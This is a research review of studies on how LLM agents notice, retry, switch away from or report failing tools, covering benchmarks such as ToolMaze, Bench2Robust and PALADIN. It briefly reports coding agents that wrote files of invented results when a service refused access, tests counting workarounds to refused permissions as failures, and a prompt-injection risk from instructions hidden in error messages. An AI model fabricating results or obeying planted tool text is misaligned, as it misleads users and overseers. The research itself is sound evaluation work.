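### Results on other and newer models

No one appears to have published ToolMaze scores for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or other frontier models newer than those in the original study, so the benchmark's results cover frontier models only as of the first half of 2026.

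Later ToolMaze runs mostly agree with the original study. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested models on 80 of the harder tasks (C3 and C4) with silent faults. Without the paper's added tool, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 13 of the 80, or 16%, close to the 17% it averaged on such tasks in the original study. Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 completed five each, and Qwen 3.7 Plus completed three. Letting the two DeepSeek models reason at length before each answer made almost no difference, with one going from 14 completed tasks to 13 and the other from 13 to 14. This is evidence against Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that agents need slower, more deliberate reasoning, at least for silent faults.

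In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) ran seven open models on 180 ToolMaze tasks. When the prompt included a checklist for inspecting results, the models completed 55.5% of tasks with no fault, 38.3% with explicit faults and 23.2% with silent ones.

Dip and colleagues also found a flaw in ToolMaze's agent loop. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the program ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model could proceed as if all the calls had run. Dip and colleagues corrected this in their own runs. The flaw may have lowered some of the original scores, especially for models that often write several calls at once, which is another reason to be careful when comparing model families.

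Dip and colleagues tested a program that sends every call twice and passes on the second response. When ToolMaze's silent fault affected only the first call, this blind retrying led to success in 60.4% of runs, more than the elaborate checking system they had designed. On their own benchmark, where the fault repeats on every call, agents gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs with blind retrying and 74.0% without it. An agent can therefore look robust to silent faults without noticing them if the faults disappear when the call is repeated.

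Other tests of newer frontier models gave very different results for explicit and silent faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026, not the Gupta behind *ReliabilityBench*) had agents file issues and reports in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, while the much older GPT-4o mini failed some of them. But the tasks were small, the prompt supplied the text to write, and a program outside the model already handled some of the recovery. Success required retrying or checking what had already happened, not finding a substitute tool. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also found that temporary faults hardly affected coding agents. They solved 60.8% of problems with no fault, 61.5% when the version-control tool failed for two calls, and 60.0% when the program that runs their code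 did.

Dip and colleagues found that newer models often fail when faults are silent and lasting. They asked three GPT-5.6 models how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, while the catalogue's server returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. When the server worked correctly, Sol was the most accurate of the three, with 98.6% of its answers correct. These faults are harder than ToolMaze's because a plausible count contains no contradiction, and the agent can expose the error only by sending more queries and comparing the totals.

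## Experiments that score noticing, switching and finishing separately

A single success score can't distinguish an agent that misses faults from one that notices them but doesn't switch tools, and neither can a single recovery rate like the one in ToolMaze. Suppose `book_trip` is broken and two agents each get the user a seat 40.5% of the time. The first agent notices the fault in only half of its runs. When it does, it switches to the other two tools 90% of the time, and 90% of those attempts end in a booking (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405). The second agent notices the fault 90% of the time but switches in only half of those cases, and 90% of those attempts also end in a booking. An error message clear enough to raise the first agent's noticing to 90% would raise its success to 73%, but it would do little for the second agent, which already notices most faults.

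Two studies from October 2026 measure the steps separately. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan scores whether agents notice a fault, change their approach and reach the outcome they would have reached without it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compares what agents think of a failing tool with what they do about it.

### Four faults in the same tasks

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, where agents work in small simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. The user usually makes about five requests in turn, and the agent's tool calls change the state of the environment. Kraishan ran each task without a fault and with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently corrupted result. A fault occurred only once per run.

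The six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model and an ordinary model. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 runs, because in the others the agent never called the tool that was due to fail.

The main measures were:

- **Noticing:** another model read the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It didn't know which runs contained a fault.
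- **Replanning:** the agent's next call differed from the failed one, either in the tool or in the arguments.
- **Recovery:** the environment ended in exactly the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

### Noticing depends on the error message

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit failures and 58.8% of the silent ones, which fits the gap that Zhu and colleagues found in ToolMaze. Agents noticed the three explicit faults about equally often (91.2 to 91.6%), even though the faults call for different responses.

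Agents reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls in fault-free runs, so some of their reports of silent faults were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with real faults. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate when they miss a fault, they noticed about 44% of silent faults and 88% of explicit ones. This correction is rough, and with only 24 tasks, the uncorrected 58.8% for silent faults could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 71%.

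For the Claude pair, Kraishan also added a prompt line asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. The share of silent faults the agent noticed hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar split when they tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The best agent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) passed 105 of the 120 scenarios and the weakest (Llama 3.3 70B) passed 77. Together, the agents passed 184 of 200 runs with timeouts, server errors, refused permissions or renamed fields, but only 95 of 200 with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The remaining scenarios were attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output. To pass, an agent mostly has to notice the fault and report it honestly, and working around a refused permission counts as a failure. The scores are therefore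 little evidence of whether these agents could have found another route. Adding a program that retried failed calls raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on outdated data fell from 4 to 3.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same family, and replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model think of another action more than it helps it check a result. Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen pair, where noticing fell by 16.6 points and replanning rose by 17.8. The drop in noticing for Claude depends on the method of analysis. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

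The study's measure of replanning could produce part of this pattern. An agent that doesn't notice a silent fault goes on to the next step of the task, which counts as replanning because it is a different call. An agent that gets suspicious and repeats the call to check the value doesn't get credit for replanning. A model that misses more silent faults will therefore tend to appear to replan more. Kraishan doesn't break replanning down by fault, so the size of this effect is unknown.

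The score for noticing has a similar problem, because an agent that recognizes a fault without mentioning it counts as missing it. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this if they reason through a problem and then write only a short message.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can instead make agents less likely to repeat a tool's errors. The study gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a code executor and a second model that summarized documents, then checked whether the wrong content reached the agent's final answer. With web search, it did in 75.7% of cases for the larger Qwen3 model without reasoning and 57.7% with reasoning. With the code executor, the rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Reasoning also helped the smaller Qwen3 model with all three tools. The Qwen result in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*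 is therefore not enough to conclude that reasoning makes agents more likely to accept wrong tool results.

### Why recovery needs a baseline of 63.3%

In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An agent that handled every fault perfectly would therefore have a measured recovery rate of about 63%, because it would often end in a different state from the run used for comparison.

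| Fault | Noticed | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% (false alarms) | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Compared with the baseline, the loss from timeouts is about 4 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Without that comparison, agents would appear to have failed to recover from 40% of timeouts. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

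Comparisons between models also need the fault-free baseline, because the raw recovery rates mostly reflect how consistent each model is. The ordinary Claude model's fault-free runs agreed with each other 84.4% of the time, and it recovered in 68.3% of runs with faults, about 16 points lower. DeepSeek-V3's fault-free runs agreed only 41.7% of the time, and it recovered in 42.1% of runs with faults, so faults did not measurably lower its score. These baselines are rough, since each comes from only 24 tasks.

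The final state also leaves out what the agent told the user. If a corrupted price appears only in the agent's answer, the environment still ends up correct and the run counts as a recovery. This is probably why silent corruption hardly lowered recovery even though agents missed 41% of these faults.

It also helps explain why noticing seemed to make no difference. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. But among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the odds were 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

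### What the missing tool measures

Runs with the renamed parameter are a better comparison for the missing-tool runs than fault-free runs are. Both faults affected a tool that the reference solution uses and typically occurred at the fifth step, and agents noticed them equally often. Yet the recovery rate was 59.2% with the renamed parameter and 39.9% with the missing tool. Since detection rates were the same, the difference must come from what happened after agents noticed the fault.

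Poor backup planning could explain this difference only if the tool stayed missing and another route existed. Kraishan is inconsistent about whether the tool stayed missing. The description of the method states that each fault fires once and that later calls behave normally, which would mean the tool came back, but the results section calls the missing tool the one fault that no retry can undo. The paper also never mentions whether any task had an equivalent tool.

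If the tool did come back, one retry would have worked, and the low recovery rate would mean that agents sensibly believed the message and gave up on the tool. If the tool stayed missing and nothing could replace it, even a perfect planner couldn't have made the changes that required it. Runs could still have counted as recoveries if the missing tool only looked up information. The 39.9% therefore reflects the loss of needed tools as well as any weakness in backup planning.

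The scoring also penalizes agents that respond well. If all the tools for a booking are unavailable, an agent that stops and explains this to the user counts as failing to recover. An agent that finds another way to make the booking but leaves a slightly different record in the system also counts as failing.

The renamed parameter is also an imperfect test of whether an agent can fix a call. If later calls behaved normally, the old parameter name worked again right after the error. An agent that sensibly tried a new name would then have received a real error, which may be why this fault added the most steps.

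### Judging a tool useless and continuing to use it

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* concentrates on switching. Agents answer questions that require two facts, with a tool that searches ten paragraphs, two of which contain those facts. They have eight actions, including the final answer. When the search tool fails, it returns a paragraph from a different question, so the result looks normal but is irrelevant. In some runs the tool never works, and in others it recovers after one to three failures or breaks partway through.

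After each result, the researchers copied the agent's conversation, asked in the copy whether the result had been useful, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time.

Most of them kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. Stopping would have helped, because Claude got 114 of the 284 right from memory when the researchers' program forced it to answer at that point.

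Agents often stated a judgment in their own reasoning. For the four open models, that judgment matched the answer to the extra question in 87 to 96% of the cases checked, which suggests that the judgment was not just a product of being asked.

The basic prompt also didn't tell agents that their actions were limited or that they could answer from memory, so continuing to search may have seemed reasonable. When the researchers added both facts, the three smaller open models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the limit was doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth, so they were responding to the deadline rather than to the failing tool.

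A more direct test of this compared agents at the same step. For example, after four results, one agent might have judged all four useless, while another found the second useful and the last two useless. An agent that keeps track of the evidence should be more likely to stop in the first case, but the four open models were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to stop in that case.

Some of that may come from agents answering because they had already found something useful. In a further analysis that accounted for this, each additional useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of stopping by only 1 to 2 points. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help.

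Reasoning made Qwen3-32B give up on the search tool much sooner. When the tool never worked, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning and 11% without. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Its average success still rose from 46% to 54%, because it often knew the answer. Like the reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment, it acted more readily without becoming clearly more sensitive to the evidence.

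### When a working backup was available

The researchers' experiment with a backup that never failed is a closer test of finding another route than answering from memory is. In the prompt, they described the second tool, `backup_search`, as slower and more expensive, and told agents to use it when the ordinary search didn't give useful results. The table shows the results when the ordinary search never worked. The "switch rule" was a program that disabled the ordinary search after five useless results in a row.

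| Model | Switched by the fourth action | Ever switched | Correct without the rule | Correct with the switch rule | Correct when the ordinary search worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 33% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 62% | 23.0% | 29.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 79% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 99% | 59.7% | 60.3% | 67.7% |

The researchers decided in advance to count a model as switching if it used the backup by the fourth action on at least half of the questions. Both Qwen3 models passed, and Llama clearly failed. Qwen2.5-7B missed the threshold by one point but eventually switched on 62% of questions, so it is better described as slow and unreliable at switching.

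Poor judgment is unlikely to explain these differences, since all four models recognized irrelevant results almost every time in the main test. They did less well (76 to 97%) in a harder test where the pages were on topic but lacked the necessary sentences, though that test had no backup tool.

The Qwen3 models usually switched after the first useless result. This was the right choice with a reliable backup available, but the prompt also advised it, so this shows only that these models can follow advice about a named substitute.

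With the switch rule, every model used the backup on more than 90% of questions. Llama's accuracy rose most, from 5.0% to 22.3%, while Qwen3-32B had almost no room to improve. When averaged with runs where the search worked or recovered, the gain shrank to 5.4 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, with no clear gain for the other two models.

Even with the rule, Llama answered far fewer questions than when the ordinary search worked. One reason is that the switch comes only after five failed searches, which leaves three of the eight actions, just enough for two backup searches and an answer. An earlier switch might have helped more.

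But Llama also had trouble after switching. Without the rule, it switched on 33% of questions and got 5% of all questions right, so at most about 15% of its switches led to a correct answer. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 60% for Qwen3-32B. Part of the gap comes from Llama switching later and being weaker at these questions in general.

Switching also depended on what else the agent could do. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B about the action limit and allowed it to answer from memory, it switched by the fourth action on 31% of questions, down from 73%. On 44% of questions it answered without trying the backup. Its success rate barely changed (34.7% against 36.7%), so a low switching rate doesn't always mean an agent is stuck.

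### Noticing, leaving and arriving

The backup experiment gives the best evidence that noticing a bad tool and switching away from it are separate steps. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between agents' written reasoning and their answers. Some agents questioned a tool's result and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

This gap also appears when models decide whether to call a tool in the first place. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model judged a tool necessary and whether it would call one. Most of the mistakes arose in the step from that judgment to the action.

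*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that reasoning can nearly close the gap between a model's judgment and its actions when a task always requires a tool. It measured the gap as the share of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The gap was 42.6 points for a large Qwen3 model without reasoning and 2.0 points for the version with reasoning.

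If an agent keeps calling a tool it has identified as useless, that is weak evidence that backup planning is a separate ability. The same gap between identifying a problem and acting on it could also stop models from fixing their own mistakes.

These experiments provide the least evidence about finishing a task another way, the step where backup planning should differ most from self-correction. Kraishan's tasks may not have had another solution, and the backup in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* was a ready-made replacement. A better test would take the broken tool away from every agent at the same point, so that differences in noticing the failure and abandoning the tool couldn't affect the result. It would then compare how well the same models use a simple substitute, build a new sequence of steps and correct a faulty call.

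## Intervention studies: clearer error messages, outside recovery systems and training

An intervention study changes one thing about an agent and tests the same agent again. Suppose a clearer error message raises a model's rate of fixing faulty `book_trip` calls from 50% to 80% but leaves its rate of switching to the other two tools at 40%. The message would have improved one skill without improving the other in the same model, so differences in model size or developer can't explain the result. If the message raises both rates, they may share a cause, though that cause could simply be noticing the failure.

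An error message can also separate the two scores simply because it usually contains nothing about other routes. Switching would then stay at 40% even if both skills depended on the same ability. Training is a stronger test, because practice at fixing calls might make a model better at diagnosis or planning in general. The most informative experiment would train a model only to fix its own mistakes, then block a tool while leaving another route open.

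### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues kept the text of an error the same and changed where the model read it. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters across two experiments. In the first, eight models each worked through 60 scenarios with simple lookup tools, such as one that returns a flight's status. A call failed, and the correct next step was to repeat it if the error was transient, correct it if the error was fixable, or stop and tell the user if the error was unrecoverable.

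The researchers either left the error in the tool's result, where agents normally find it, or put it in a note at the end of the user's request and deleted the failed call from the conversation. In half of the conversations, they added a sentence that named the right next step, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the published scores.

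| Where the error appeared | Repeated the call (transient) | Corrected the call (fixable) | Stopped (unrecoverable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 36% | 42% | 88% |
| Tool result, with guidance | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Note in the user's request | 98% | 96% | 73% |
| Note in the user's request, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Without help, seven of the eight models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 42% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. Qwen3-8B also corrected only 2% of the fixable calls, but it stopped after every unrecoverable error. Llama-3.1-8B did nearly the opposite. It repeated the call after 98% of transient errors and corrected 98% of the fixable calls, but stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors. We would expect these scores if Qwen3-8B gave up after any error and Llama-3.1-8B called again after any error. Neither model seems to have used the content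 of the error message much, so a perfect score on one kind of error is weak evidence of skill.

In some models, guidance in the tool result had very different effects on correcting calls and repeating them. Qwen3-8B went from 2% to 100% on correcting calls but only from 0% to 8% on repeating them, although the guidance named the right step in both cases. When the researchers moved the same guidance into the user's request, the model did both 100% of the time. It was evidently able to repeat calls, but something about instructions in a tool's output had kept it from doing so. An aid that improves one response but not another is therefore not enough to show that the two depend on separate abilities, because the form of the aid may have worked for only one of them.

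### Why Llama did not stop

A drawback of deleting the failed call was that, with the note and guidance in the user's request, Llama-3.1-8B did not stop after any of the 60 unrecoverable errors. In 55 of them, it kept calling the same tool until the five-turn limit. Stronger wording did not help, and the model still stopped in none of the 60 cases when told "Do not call any tool again."

Changing the structure of the conversation did work. When the researchers kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases, and in 58 of 60 when the conversation contained three of its own failed calls. Woo and colleagues built their second experiment on this finding and compared two ways of delivering the same note. One deleted the failed call, as before, and the other kept it and added the note in a new user turn.

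With the new turn, Llama-3.1-8B stopped after 98% of unrecoverable errors. The larger Llama-3.3-70B already stopped 95% of the time without any aid. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and rose to 100% when they kept the call and added the turn. Outside the Llama family, the choice changed results by only −2.8 to +1.1 points. The new turn also had a small drawback for Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated the call after 82% of transient errors instead of 100%.

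The researchers then inserted errors at 30 points in long, real sessions of a coding agent. Putting the note in a new turn raised the share of correct next steps by 34.4 percentage points for each of the two models tested, to 55.6% and 57.8%, still far below the near-perfect scores in the short scenarios. The method also carries a security risk, which the researchers did not evaluate. Text from a tool gains authority when it appears in a user turn, and an attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in an error message.

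### What improved on whole tasks

In a more practical test, Woo and colleagues built the method into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. The engine had to detect and classify errors by their wording, without knowing which faults the researchers had injected. On ToolMaze, the method raised success under explicit faults by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

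| Models | Fault | Passed without the aid | Passed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion parameters | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Transient | 45% | 55% |
| 32–70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51% | 62% |

Almost all of the small models' gain came from transient faults, while the larger models gained about equally on transient and permanent faults. The researchers used ToolMaze's simplest tasks, which offer no alternative route when a tool is permanently broken. A model passed these permanent-fault tasks if it reached the broken tool and then called no other tool, so a model that looked for a substitute would have failed. The larger models' 11-point gain on permanent faults therefore means that they stopped correctly more often.

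The engine's rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and gave no guidance for 66.3%. When the researchers instead supplied guidance from a program given the exact type of each fault, success was 16.8 points higher for the small models and 18.5 points higher for the large ones. So the main gains are probably well below what accurate messages could achieve.

On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the aid had no measurable effect (−1.1 points for the small models and +0.5 for the large ones). These tasks are scored on the final state, which one better decision midway through a long conversation may not change. The engine also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, the fault most likely to call for another route, because its rules class the error messages for that fault as ambiguous.

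A final test ran a real coding agent on six small tasks with two Qwen3 models. Each task needed data from a service, and in one version the service always refused access. With the aid, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, after one request per run. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model reported the problem in four of six runs and the 32-billion-parameter model in three of six. In five of the 12 runs without the aid, the agent wrote a file of invented results, and in at least two of those five it also reported the problem. When the service failed only twice and then recovered, the larger model passed all six tasks with the aid and three without it, while the smaller model passed two with it and three without it. With only six tasks per model, the test shows only that the aid made the agent stop and report the problem honestly more often in these runs.

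These experiments therefore cover retrying, fixing and stopping, but none includes a case where switching to another tool is the right response. Adding one would be simple, requiring only a sentence saying that the tool is gone and that other tools can do its job. The warning in ToolMaze's prompt came close to this, and it improved retrying and stopping more than switching.

Two other results that Woo and colleagues cite involve aids that name alternatives. Ray and Goyal used outside programs to check an agent's proposed actions and, when the programs rejected one, gave the agent a list of allowed actions. For one model, repairs rose from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks. These were the agent's own errors, so listing alternatives can help with more than outages. Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a notice to silently corrupted results in ToolMaze that named both the problem and the tools available for recovery.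 Success rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but the gain can't be attributed separately to identifying the problem or to suggesting a remedy. More than 70% of the runs still failed.

### Advice that includes substitute tools

Bench2Robust, with its mixture of tasks that need a retry, tasks that need a switch and impossible tasks, is better suited to the question. Chen and colleagues added a block of advice to the agent's instructions, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It contained:

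- a map showing which tools can stand in for which others
- rules, such as retrying at least once and checking that a substitute returned every field the task needs
- an estimate, for each tool and kind of error, of how often the agent still completes the task after that error

The estimate is α/(α + β), where α is the number of past runs that succeeded after the error, β is the number that failed, and each includes a starting value. If α is 6 and β is 4, the agent reads 0.6. This isn't the chance that a retry will work, because a run can succeed after an error for reasons other than a retry.

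The researchers also trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its better-scoring behaviour more likely. The next table shows success on 402 held-out customer-service tasks with faults. In the last column, the agent had five extra tools for getting the same information in other ways.

| Model | Aid | Original tools | With five added tools |
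|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Advice | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Advice | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Both | 41.4% | 44.6% |

These scores again combine tasks that needed a retry with tasks that needed a switch, so the closest available alternative to separate results is to compare the two columns. The advice helped less when more substitutes were available. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.8 points with the original tools and 11.7 with the added ones, and the larger model gained 6.0 and 1.8. If the map of substitutes had produced most of the gain, the advice should have helped more with the added tools.

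That suggests much of the benefit came from better retrying and checking. But the comparison is rough, because the original set already contained some equivalent tools, and adding five more changed which tools the researchers could block.

Another experiment tested parts of the advice separately on all 1,339 tasks, including those from training. With the original tools, the success rate was 23.2% with no advice, 24.9% with the estimates alone, 33.7% with the map and rules plus uninformative estimates, and 37.8% with the complete advice. Most of the gain therefore came from the map and rules, but the researchers did not test one without the other. Doing so would have been close to an ideal test of whether backup planning is separate from self-correction, since the map should mainly help switching and some of the rules should mainly help retrying.

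In the main results, a program also updated the estimates after every test task, based on whether the benchmark scored the task as a success. With these updates, the complete advice reached 41.6% in the larger experiment. A deployed agent rarely gets such feedback, so the 37.8% reached without updates is more realistic.

The benefit of advice varied with the kind of error. For the smaller model with its original tools, advice raised success by 18 to 25 points in runs with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or garbled responses, and by about 12 points in runs with login errors or changed parameters. It lowered success by 4.6 points when a tool silently returned a wrong value. Advice on handling errors is of little use to an agent that sees no error, which is consistent with the ToolMaze results on silent faults.

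### Training on faults in tools

Chen and colleagues trained their models on 937 tasks in five phases. The first phase contained only tasks that the agent could solve by its original route. Later phases added blocked tools and then impossible tasks. In the last phase, 30% of tasks left the original route open, 45% required a switch and 25% were impossible. The agent earned full reward for completing a task, or less if it took many steps or repeated itself. It earned partial credit for getting some required actions right, but nothing extra for stopping correctly.

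Training raised the smaller model's success by 6.3 points with the original tools and by 6.9 points when five more tools were added. Adding those tools raised success by 11.8 points without training and by 12.4 points with it, so training did not visibly improve the model's use of alternatives. For the larger model, the added tools helped slightly less after training. These results are only indirect evidence about switching to alternatives, and each comes from a single training run.

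Some individual runs show signs of switching tools. In one, the trained model tried to look up a customer's order and received an error about an unknown field. It then used a different tool to list all the customer's orders and completed the exchange the customer wanted. The untrained model, given the same task but different random faults, transferred the customer to a human after its first failed call.

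The success rate without faults hardly changed (64.3% before training and 64.5% after), so fault handling can improve separately from general competence. The study did not measure self-correction, so it can't show whether fault handling is separate from that too.

The test tasks were new, but the nine kinds of fault were the same as in training. Without advice, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general set of function calls, both with unfamiliar tools. Its gain on telecom tasks was within the noise. Even login errors in this benchmark were usually random and could clear on the next call, so the model may have learned to retry after errors that would be permanent in a real service.

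### Training on a mixture of errors

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain in *PALADIN*. They took records of agents using tools, cut each one off at its first failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. The resulting set had more than 50,000 records, about 80% recoveries and 20% runs without errors. Training gave extra weight to the recovery steps.

Some of the errors were the agent's own, such as inventing a tool or an argument, and others came from outside, such as timeouts and server errors. The trained agent also had help at run time from a program that compared each new error with a bank of more than 55 example failures and supplied the remedy for the closest one.

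For Gemma 3 12B, the share of failures recovered rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract also gives 89.86%). Removing the bank of examples shows how much of this gain came from training. The paper also includes a baseline agent that was not trained this way but could choose from prepared remedies, which allows a comparison between training and prepared remedies.

| Model | Neither | Prepared remedies only | Training only | Both |
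|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

For all four models, prepared remedies alone did more than training alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline also had a second model that checked each call, and it received the remedies only about 70% of the time. In Bench2Robust, too, advice at run time helped the smaller model more than training did. Much of what agents lacked in these tests seems to have been knowledge of what to do, which a short text can supply.

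The exact figures are hard to trust because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools in the test, and scored the results using guidelines that named the expected recovery. A model trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries would have an advantage with this grader even if its recoveries were no better than another model's.

Vuddanti and colleagues also report a test with errors that were absent from the example bank, but nearly all its scores are identical to those from the main test. Llama's recovery, for example, rises from 21.8% to 79.8% in both. It's therefore unclear whether the paper contains separate results for new errors.

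The gains may also have little to do with switching tools. The recovery rate counts retrying, fixing the call, switching tools and stopping with an explanation equally. The paper prints remedies for 11 common failures, and only two of them, for a missing resource and for a response the agent can't read, include using another tool. In both cases, the agent should first check its own call or retry. The other remedies are mostly to wait and retry, correct the request, or stop. A model could follow most of this advice without planning an alternative route.

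### Training only on the model's own mistakes

In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to recover only from their own errors, which were calls that had the wrong format or differed from a reference answer. This training is the first half of the experiment that would be most informative.

The method extends GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a task, eight in this study, and each attempt gets a score:

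advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. If all eight attempts in a group fail equally badly, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues instead take a failed attempt, add an error message and have the model make a new group of attempts from that point. Some of these usually succeed, so the model can learn what distinguishes a good correction from a bad one. A second model writes the error messages. It can see the correct call but has to describe the mistake without revealing that call.

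On tasks with several user requests each, Qwen3-8B reached 42.75% accuracy after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after the new method. On average, the share of tasks it completed after making at least one error rose by 5.7 points, while the share it completed without any error rose by 1.75 points. Most of the gain therefore came from better self-correction. The new method still led by 5 points when both had the same number of updates, so the gain wasn't a result of more training.

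Clear error messages also mattered during training. When every error produced the same generic message, accuracy was 44.0%, roughly a third of the way from ordinary GRPO's accuracy to the full method's. In one file-handling task, the fully trained model searched for a misplaced file before trying again, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO invented a parameter for the command.

The experiment did not test backup planning, because no tool went down and no task required a substitute. The closest measure is a category of tasks in which a function the agent needs is missing. Qwen3-8B scored 41.0% on these after ordinary GRPO and 43.5% after the new method, which adds practice at corrections. Two other training methods without that practice scored 44.5% and 45.0%. With the new method, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the 1.7-billion-parameter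 model did not improve.

This pattern is too uneven to tell whether practice at self-correction helps models handle missing tools, let alone find another route. Running these models on the blocked tools of *Hell or High Water* or on ToolMaze's permanent faults would be a much better test. If the 5.7-point gain in self-correction came with no gain in switching to another route, training would have improved one skill without the other, and the wording of an error message couldn't explain the difference.

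### Programs that recover on the model's behalf

Bholani's routing program showed that software can find another route without calling the model. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) adds more ways to respond to failure. An orchestrator is the software around a model that runs its tool calls and decides what happens next. The one in this paper detects signs of failure, classifies each failure, chooses a remedy for that class, and checks the result, all within a limited number of attempts. If a tool times out or is unavailable, the orchestrator can retry after a pause, substitute an equivalent tool, or make a plan that doesn't need the missing one.

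In a simulation with 100 tasks and varying failure rates, the orchestrator completed 98.8% of runs. A program that only retried completed 94.5%, one that replanned from the beginning completed 93.8%, and one with no recovery completed 70.1%. The choice of remedy mattered most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the success rate was 94.0% for the orchestrator, 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five, all three were above 99%. Removing the orchestrator's failure classes lowered its success rate under faults from 99.3% to 95.7%.

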